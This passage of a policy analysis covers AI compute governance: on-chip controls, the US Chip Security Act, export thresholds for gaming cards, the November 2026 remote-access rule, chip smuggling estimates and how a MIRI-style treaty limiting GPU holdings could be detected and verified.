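| Usage meters | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Expiring licences with off-switches | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
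| Limits on linking chips | Speculative | No clear way to build it yet |
| Shared control of training runs | Speculative | No clear way to build it yet |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules.

Chips may not need perfect security. Ansari argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on, because no design will keep out every determined state. This is sensible for a data centre with inspectors, but a broken seal on a card in someone's home would go unnoticed unless an official visited or the card sent an automatic alert.

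Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the full mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to bring chips under supervision, so it relies on moving the chips into monitored buildings. In 2025, Peter Barnett and colleagues at MIRI still rated the technological readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low and noted that there were no working prototypes.

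Location checks have since advanced a good deal. NVIDIA made a monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, and by November it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the company's count, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA's tracking software estimates a chip's position from network delays and other readings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The delays are enough to suggest which country a chip is in, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

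The program also collects a lot of usage data, such as power, temperature and how busy each chip is, but it can't change how the chips run. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with the H100's generation and the two after it, and on the two newer generations it can verify cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

NVIDIA's monitoring software is already a product, which puts it well ahead of the other mechanisms, but it depends on the owner's cooperation. The customer installs and manages it, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would stop much smuggling while operators could decline it. NVIDIA later announced, in November 2026, that it would require the software for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the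 United States. It hasn't said how it will punish those that don't comply.

### The US Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some kind of location check for exported chips. Bill Huizenga of Michigan and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

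Huizenga then offered a version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to check whether smugglers have diverted a chip, but it need not be in the chip. Regular inspections at the buyer's site, or statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, could be used instead of timed messages from a server.

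Under this text, the rules would not cover gaming cards, whether in the United States or abroad. The text exempts products that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", and separately exempts every chip inside the United States. The first exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets the product, so a server card built around the same chip as an RTX 5090 could still be covered outside the United States.

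Earlier versions defined the covered products more loosely. A July 2025 draft before the U.S. House of Representatives identified them by their export-control numbers and allowed, but did not require, the Secretary to narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres. A gaming card with one of those numbers could have fallen under the rules until the Secretary removed it.

The June text also doesn't direct the Secretary to require a feature that limits where a chip can run, a kill switch, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. It leaves the Secretary's other export powers unchanged, so it doesn't rule out such requirements in the future.

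The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and NVIDIA didn't comment, but the spread of Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe. The cost to the government is not much of an obstacle either, as the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Congress would need to approve $12 million in spending up to 2031.

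Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the law would be too slow and too easy to fool. The original bill required the first mechanisms within 180 days, and the later text allows a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so smugglers could prepare for them. In one smuggling case, American prosecutors accuse the defendants of using replica servers to deceive inspectors. A check that uses a timed message to the real chips would be much harder to fool this way, but the Secretary could choose to rely on inspections.

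By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but was not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final text was still unpublished, so the exemption for gaming cards could change, though the sources said the bills had changed very little. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described its aim as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States". Taken literally, that would include a gaming card in a traveller's laptop, which the June text exempts.

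### Chips that people already own

A government can't add a guarantee processor or a sealed case to an RTX 4090 that somebody bought in 2022. The H100 is a better candidate for new controls because it already has counters and a protected area for secret keys, and NVIDIA could write new firmware to use them. But somebody has to install the firmware, and if the owner declines, the chip works as before. FlexHEGs could enforce updates only because their guarantee processors would block a chip that hadn't been updated.

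NVIDIA has some power over cloud companies that want its newest chips, since it can refuse to supply them. It has much less power over a gamer who is happy with an old card. A gamer who stopped updating the card's software might eventually have trouble running new games, but this wouldn't matter to someone who had bought 50 cards to train a model in secret.

Manufacturers could build restrictions into new gaming cards. NVIDIA tried this in 2021 with a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its consumer cards, but the restriction did not last.

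Old chips become less of a problem for controlling the frontier over time. New chips are so much faster that a few years of sales could put most of the world's AI computing power into chips with new controls. This helps much less with a limit as low as MIRI's. Sixteen H100s from 2023 that still worked in 2034 would be as fast as they are today, and better algorithms would let their owner do more with them.

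## Export rules that already reach gaming cards

Since November 2023, US export law has required companies to get government permission to ship the RTX 4090, a gaming card, to China. Slower cards in the same range have stayed outside the rule. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of a hardware limit that affects consumer products. But the rule is meant to keep computing power away from rival states, and it doesn't limit what anyone in the United States may own, so an animation studio in Ohio could buy 4,000 RTX 4090s without breaking it.

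### How the RTX 4090 came under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, first controlled AI chips in October 2022. Those controls applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. The RTX 4090 was fast enough, but it connected only through an ordinary PCIe slot, so exporters could still send it to China. NVIDIA also made versions of its A100 and H100 data-centre chips with slower links, the A800 and H800, so that it could sell them in China.

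A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The bureau replaced the link-speed test with one for "performance density", as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area, so a maker can't avoid the rule by selling many small, efficient chips instead of one big one. The bureau also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop firms from sending chips to China through other countries.

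A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Exporters of some weaker chips have to notify the bureau first. If the maker neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, as with consumer cards, only the 4,800 threshold applies. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,280, which is 10% above that threshold.

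NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, so it needs a licence. The RTX 4070 Ti gaming card uses the same type of chip and is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560, but it doesn't need a licence under the easier test for gaming cards. Even above a TPP of 4,800, an exporter of gaming cards can notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence, though the bureau can still require one.

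MIRI's draft treaty applies regardless of what a chip was sold for, whereas the US rule depends on the maker's marketing, but only up to a certain speed. The US approach is a sensible compromise for a rule about single chips, because it doesn't affect most gamers and a maker can't avoid the export controls on a very fast chip by calling it a gaming card.

### The cards NVIDIA made for China

NVIDIA responded to the 4,800 TPP threshold by making gaming cards that fall just below it. The letter D in a card's name marks a version for China. The TPP figures here are derived from NVIDIA's advertised speeds.

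| Card | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 line |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 10% above |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 2% below |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 40% above |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 1% below |

NVIDIA switched off about a tenth of the cores in the RTX 4090 D, which made it a little slower at games as well as at AI. The RTX 5090 D kept all 21,760 cores and lost speed mainly in AI arithmetic, so it was barely slower at games. NVIDIA later released a third card, the RTX 5090 D V2. According to Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme*, it has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a narrower memory connection, which makes it less attractive for AI work.

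A gamer in Shanghai can legally buy a card close to an RTX 5090, but not the RTX 5090 itself. Lautier writes in *RTX 5090 : les États-Unis traquent la contrebande de GPU jusqu'à la caisse* that many full-speed cards still reach China through unofficial channels.

The reduced cards show a weakness of any limit applied to each chip separately. A thousand RTX 5090 Ds have the combined TPP of about 300 H100s, yet each card passes the test. A possession limit like MIRI's avoids this problem because it applies to the cards' combined total, but it also covers places like the gaming café.

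A card like the RTX 5090 D would also let owners keep more cards under a computing limit. The MIRI limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow 53 of them, compared with 37 ordinary RTX 5090s. With the reduced card, the animation studio's 40 cards would come to 12 H100-equivalents instead of 17, and the gaming café's 50 would come to 15 instead of 21. If NVIDIA sold the reduced card everywhere, both businesses would be legal under the MIRI limit without a special exemption, though they would still exceed the limit of eight in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The café's customers would hardly notice the change, but the studio might mind more, since some artists use AI tools.

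### The form at Micro Center

Export rules have started to create paperwork for people who have no plans to export anything. In autumn 2026 Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops, began asking buyers of the RTX 5090 to sign an "Advanced Computing Product Purchaser Declaration". The details come from a Reddit post by a customer in Tustin, California, who bought a workstation containing the card. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* mentions a second customer who reported the same form at a shop in Columbus, Ohio.

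According to Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, the form asks for:

- the buyer's full legal name, address, phone number and email address
- government-issued photo ID
- the name of the person who will actually use the product, if that isn't the buyer
- the place where the buyer will install it
- what the buyer intends to use it for

The form also states that Micro Center won't sell to anyone who intends to send the card out of the United States, "regardless of destination". The Tustin shop scanned the customer's driving licence as well.

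No law seems to require any of this. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion (the rerouting of chips to forbidden buyers) but doesn't appear to be mandatory. Hardwareluxx agrees and traces the form to 2025 recommendations from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau issued such guidance that May, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act wouldn't require the form either, as it exempts both gaming cards and chips inside the country.

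The pledge is stricter than the law. Someone who moved from Ohio to Canada with a gaming PC would break a promise never to take the card abroad, but the licence requirement for advanced chips doesn't apply to Canada. According to Hardwareluxx, the only penalty the form mentions is that Micro Center may refuse or reverse the sale. Prosecutors in an export case could still use a signed form as evidence that the buyer had lied.

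Micro Center hasn't explained why it introduced the form. Lautier thinks the chain wants to protect itself in case one of its cards turns up in a Chinese data centre, which seems likely. Reselling is also lucrative, as the NVIDIA RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and Lautier puts resale prices at $6,000 to $11,000. VideoCardz, a hardware news site, reported notices in the shops that forbid buying for resale and limit each customer to one RTX 5090 every 30 days. TechRadar relayed a Reddit commenter's claim that the limit is one card per customer for life. Under the 30-day limit, the animation studio would need more than three years to buy its 40 cards at Micro Center. That shop policy would be the closest thing to rationing of gaming cards in the United States.

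The form probably won't stop many smugglers. Tom's Hardware points out that the form doesn't record the card's serial number, so it can't by itself connect a card found in Shenzhen to the person who signed for it. Lautier expects the people on file to be mostly wealthy hobbyists, since networks that ship GPUs by the container don't buy them from stores in Tustin. TechRadar is a little more hopeful, because a short-term visitor who wanted to take a card home to sell would have no US address to give.

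The form is a small example of what a register of gaming cards would be like. It collects most of what a government would want to know, including where the card is and what it is for. But the information starts to go out of date as soon as the buyer leaves the shop, because nobody has to report a move or a change of use. The shop also can't check whether "gaming" was an honest answer. Some customers didn't mind the form and others called it ridiculous, though it took them only a few minutes. A legal duty to keep the information up to date for as long as they owned the card would be much more work.

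### The rule that never took effect

The export rules that cover the largest numbers of chips apply to whole countries and data centres. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

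Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could have as many chips as they liked. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo would normally get none. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) and could raise it by making security commitments to the United States.

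An exception for small buyers let a single customer outside the embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s or 4,000 RTX 5090s, and more than a hundred times what the MIRI draft would let an owner keep unmonitored. The US limit was so much higher because the government was worried about countries that might build large AI industries, while MIRI worries about anybody who could train a dangerous model.

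Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It was not formally rescinded until November 2026.

The policy on China changed direction more than once. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Drafts of a wider replacement that year had tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. In May the bureau issued guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Changes this frequent would make it very hard for an animation studio to plan its purchases around a domestic limit.

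### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries bought the hardware legally and sold computing time to customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this trade. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. (The rule refers to "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules had "AI", because of a presidential order on terminology. It covers the same kinds of chips as before, not just hardware for AI smarter than humans.)

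An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 H100s, or five NVIDIA racks of 72 B200 chips each. It would take 1,790 RTX 5090s to reach the same total. The threshold is 47 times the MIRI limit but less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import each year.

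Only the computing power that goes to those companies counts towards the threshold. A data centre in Malaysia with 2,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese firms and stay below it, but renting 800 would exceed it.

The bureau adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. MIRI's treaty drafters could use similar wording in place of the location test that catches the gaming café.

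The rule takes its list of covered chips from the older controls, so it appears to keep their easier test for consumer cards, which excludes gaming cards below 4,800 TPP but covers the RTX 5090. The main exception that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes is for recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, rather than for gaming. The high threshold and the focus on data centres protect private owners much better than any exemption does, since hardly anyone owns 1,790 RTX 5090s and rents them to Chinese companies.

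Another part of the rule could affect gamers more directly. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks the risk of smuggling is higher than usual. This applies whatever the buyer does with the chips. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it sent. A distributor importing RTX 5090s for gamers in São Paulo would not have this exemption, and would at least have to check whether another exception applied. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that most of the usual exceptions do not apply.

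The remote-access rule doesn't apply to chips in American data centres, because they haven't been exported. As National Law Review points out, the text therefore doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips there, even though the rule is aimed at such customers. A rule meant to stop dangerous training runs would have to cover these rentals, because a model trained in the United States is as dangerous as one trained abroad.

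Lawyers also doubt that the bureau has the power to do all of this. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale finds it notable that the bureau went ahead without the new law. The bureau also claims that a 2023 rule already banned some of these rentals, and wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past deals "contestable".

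The treatment of existing data centres is another warning for people who already own hardware, because it shows that export controls can restrict how chips are used long after they are sold. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that data-centre operators acting in good faith did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". Six months later, operators already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence if they wanted to continue. They could keep the chips they had bought under the earlier rules, but now needed permission to go on using them as before.

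### The Power Mac G4

The US government had the same trouble with consumer products in the 1990s, when it graded whole computers for export in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Congress later required exporters to give advance notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries.

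The officials who chose these limits had powerful machines for laboratories and armies in mind. But in August 1999, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users that exceeded the 2,000 limit. Apple used this in a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks and told viewers that the government had classified it as a weapon. The claim was exaggerated, since the law controlled where Apple could ship the machine and any American could buy one in a shop.

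President Clinton had already announced a higher limit that July, but Congress had given itself six months to review such changes, so the new limit did not apply until early 2000. For military buyers in the same countries, the limit rose from 2,000 MTOPS to 6,500, and the White House then announced increases to 12,500, 28,000, 85,000 and, in January 2002, 190,000. That is a 95-fold rise in six years. Officials argued that controlling computers anybody could buy was pointless and that the old limits mostly hurt American manufacturers. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

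The government could keep raising the limit because it wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, and a computer on sale everywhere gives nobody a lead. MIRI couldn't use this reasoning for a limit based on danger. If sixteen H100s are enough to do something catastrophic, they don't become safer when every studio can afford them. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower the limit, while faster gaming cards would bring more ordinary people up to it.

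Today's export threshold is going out of date more slowly than the one in 1999 did, because chips now improve more slowly. The threshold, a TPP of 4,800, dates from 2022 and still covers only the top gaming card in each of NVIDIA's last two ranges. The second-highest card's TPP rose from about 3,120 (the RTX 4080) to about 3,600 (the RTX 5080). At that pace, it would reach the threshold in about two more generations, and the government would have to raise the threshold or require export licences for a much more common card.

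## Enforcing the limits at home and between states

Export officials only have to check chips that cross a border. To enforce a possession limit, a government also has to find chips already in buildings, including those whose owners don't report them. In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues describe how they expect the search to go for clusters of six sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as in the earlier calculation for 16 H100s. The last column lists the methods they rate "very useful" to a government searching its own territory.

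| Cluster size | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, buying up chips, stings, watching the black market |
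| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting, buying up chips, stings, watching the black market |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | None |

The timetable follows the training times closely. For example, authorities would register clusters of 1,000 H100s by day 10, just before one of them could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The timetable is too slow for a site with 100,000 H100s, which could finish the run within three hours, so inspectors would have to be there when the treaty started. It is also too slow for further training of existing models, because a cluster would reach the lower cap on such training in a tenth of the time.

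The paper's two-year estimate for the smallest clusters conflicts with Article V of its own treaty, which gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit under supervision. The delay would leave few chips unsupervised, though, because the vast majority of AI chips are in a small number of large facilities.

Someone who owns just one H100 or one gaming card would not have to register it. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and they call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable".

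### Why satellites can't find a room of gaming cards

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, try to work out the size at which each method of detecting data centres stops working. They explain that satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove that heat. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

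A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In a test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample.

Electricity records would also do little to reveal small clusters of chips. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges. A hundred H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, as do many of the millions of mid-sized commercial customers. An electricity company would have no reason to notice the animation studio's 40 RTX 5090s, which would draw at most 23 kilowatts at NVIDIA's rating of 575 watts each, and much less at night if the studio switched them off.

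Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. MIRI's limit is 625 times lower than that. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think governments could rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They warn that the 10,000 figure depends on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

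### How a government would find small owners

For clusters of about 16 H100s, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on owners to come forward. The law would require owners to report their chips, and governments could offer to buy the chips or provide cheap electricity for them in a monitored facility. They might also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them for secret use. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch people trading chips illegally.

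These methods would probably work on most honest owners who knew about the rule. The animation studio needs customers, staff and insurance, so hiding its machine room would be a foolish risk. But its owner might not realise that gaming cards count as AI chips. Someone who bought 50 cards to train a banned model would not report them, and a sting would catch that person only if they tried to buy or sell more.

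Tips from staff also become less likely as clusters shrink. A large data centre needs builders, cooling engineers and technicians, any of whom might report it, but one person can run a room of gaming cards. Inspectors could still visit a suspicious address, but they would need legal authority to search it, especially if it is a home.

Sales records are more useful for tracking data-centre chips than for tracking gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to track new AI chips because one company dominates advanced packaging and only three make high-bandwidth memory. Gaming cards use neither, and shops sell them to the public. Koopmanschap and Barten's study is the most systematic one on detection, but it leaves out consumer GPUs, including those in studios, render farms and gaming cafés. It doesn't settle whether people could use them to break a treaty.

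A government could tolerate missing some of these owners. Somebody with 17 H100-equivalents would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas somebody with a hundred would need four months. If inspectors have limited time, they should spend it on clusters of hundreds of chips or more, where a violation could happen sooner and enforcement methods work better. The rule for smaller clusters would then depend mainly on voluntary compliance, as many tax rules do.

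This assumes that a dangerous project needs many chips in one place. Developers have spread training over many sites, though only at a smaller scale than for the leading models and with some loss of efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as these methods improve, any threshold will become harder to maintain, partly because consumer GPUs will become more useful. Inspectors would then learn less from the size of one site, and governments would need to know how many chips were unmonitored in total.

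### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

US export controls are the best available test of whether a government can keep track of AI chips, and many chips have got past them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Scher and colleagues had earlier estimated 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

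An earlier study by a Washington think tank, CNAS (2025), found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS thought the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

The estimates vary so much because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the known allegations and adjusted for undiscovered cases, assuming that authorities and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each was likely to sell.

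The public allegations amount to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of the itemised total, and neither had been proven in court when Epoch AI published. Investigators seem to learn about very large schemes eventually, but this is a poor guide to how well they would find a few dozen chips.

The larger case involves servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people associated with the company, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported. The company is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors claim the servers went through a company in Southeast Asia. Authorities arrested two of the defendants, while the third remained a fugitive.

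Prosecutors also allege that the company's compliance staff and US export officials were repeatedly deceived (Rubenfeld 2026, *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*). If the allegation is true, inspectors under a treaty would have to check that the machines in a room were real and contained the declared chips, as well as count them.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that it is under criminal investigation but has not been charged.

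The authorities were slow to act. They opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List only on 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to buy controlled American technology. The department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would divert chips, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

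That was 17 months after NVIDIA had cut the company off. If the 50,000 missing chips were in one data centre, they could reach MIRI's ban threshold in about two and a half hours. MIRI's timetable would require governments to act within days on evidence that, in this case, they took well over a year to act on.

Trade records reveal much less than these two investigations. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Their total value was about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of the Super Micro figure. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. Researchers can therefore find some small purchases, at least when the buyer is a public institution.

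The smuggling figures probably make tracking look harder than it would be under a treaty. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so smugglers can deal fairly openly once they are across the border. If China joined the treaty, its government would be looking for the chips too. But American sales records would list the wrong owners for chips that had already been smuggled in. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled is enough for about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100s. The Chinese government would be best placed to find these chips, and the United States would want some way to check that it had found them.

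### Checks between the United States and China

Under Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in the other country. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and could receive up to 20 such inspections a year. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. However, the council would have to decide unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country still wouldn't know what was in the building.

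The technical body would have to give both countries all the information it collected, to help their intelligence services. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues hope that people working on a secret project might report it because they were afraid of superintelligence.

A secret government project at the kind of hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out is a much more serious threat to the treaty than an unregistered studio. On the same assumptions as in the table, 100,000 H100s could match the largest training runs of 2025 (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in two months, and 10,000 could do it in 19 months. The animation studio's cards would take more than 900 years.

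Once a site is known, the remaining problem is to check what its chips are doing. A working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six ways to do this, which they call layers:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing
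- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They designed the layers to be largely independent, so that if a country defeated one, another would probably catch it. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, and think states could eventually be confident that others were complying.

They are much less confident about the methods available today. Until research advances substantially, a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers. For example, engineers still need to find a way to confirm from the data passing between chips that a cluster ran only its declared job, and to design suitable tamper-proof cases for servers. The other three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people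 are.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine the hardware by hand would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The argument is convincing for a data centre where inspectors work every day, and such inspections don't require new chips, but they don't help with sites that inspectors don't know about.

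None of this work would justify inspecting small businesses. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, partly because verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. By that standard, all five owners in the earlier table would be exempt, including the render farm.

### Countries that refuse to join

A country outside the treaty could try to build what the members had agreed not to. In a post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the treaty can work without every country joining, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A non-member without many chips couldn't complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time. It couldn't secretly rent chips from members, because inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. Its existing chips would gradually wear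 out or become obsolete.

Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue the work could be arrested.

MIRI would rather persuade countries to join. Members would get access to supervised chips for useful purposes, and richer ones would help poorer ones with technology and the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services, broader sanctions and visa bans.

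The plan depends on China being a member. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) say that China's several hundred older lithography machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations) in 2026. They want tighter export controls on China and are not writing about a treaty. But if they are right, China could supply itself and any other holdout from outside the agreement. This is an argument against a purely Western coalition rather than against MIRI's plan, which makes China a founding member.

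Access to chips is less certain to attract other countries. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policies that assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology. MIRI's offer relies on a similar assumption, since a country that joined would have to give up frontier AI, admit inspectors and obey a council on which it had no vote. Smaller countries might accept if the United States and China both insisted, but they could reasonably resent it.

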